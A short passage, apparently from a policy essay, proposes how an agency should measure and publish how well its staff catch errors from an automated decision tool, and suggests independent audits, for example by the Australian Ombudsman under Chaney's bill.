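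An agency should publish the share of the tool's errors that its staff catch and the share of correct outputs they wrongly change, with separate figures for decisions that help people and decisions that harm them. It should also publish the number of test cases and how it chose them. An outside body running the tests would have less reason than the agency to plant errors that are easy to catch. In Australia, the Ombudsman could run them if Parliament passed Chaney's bill and funded the audits.
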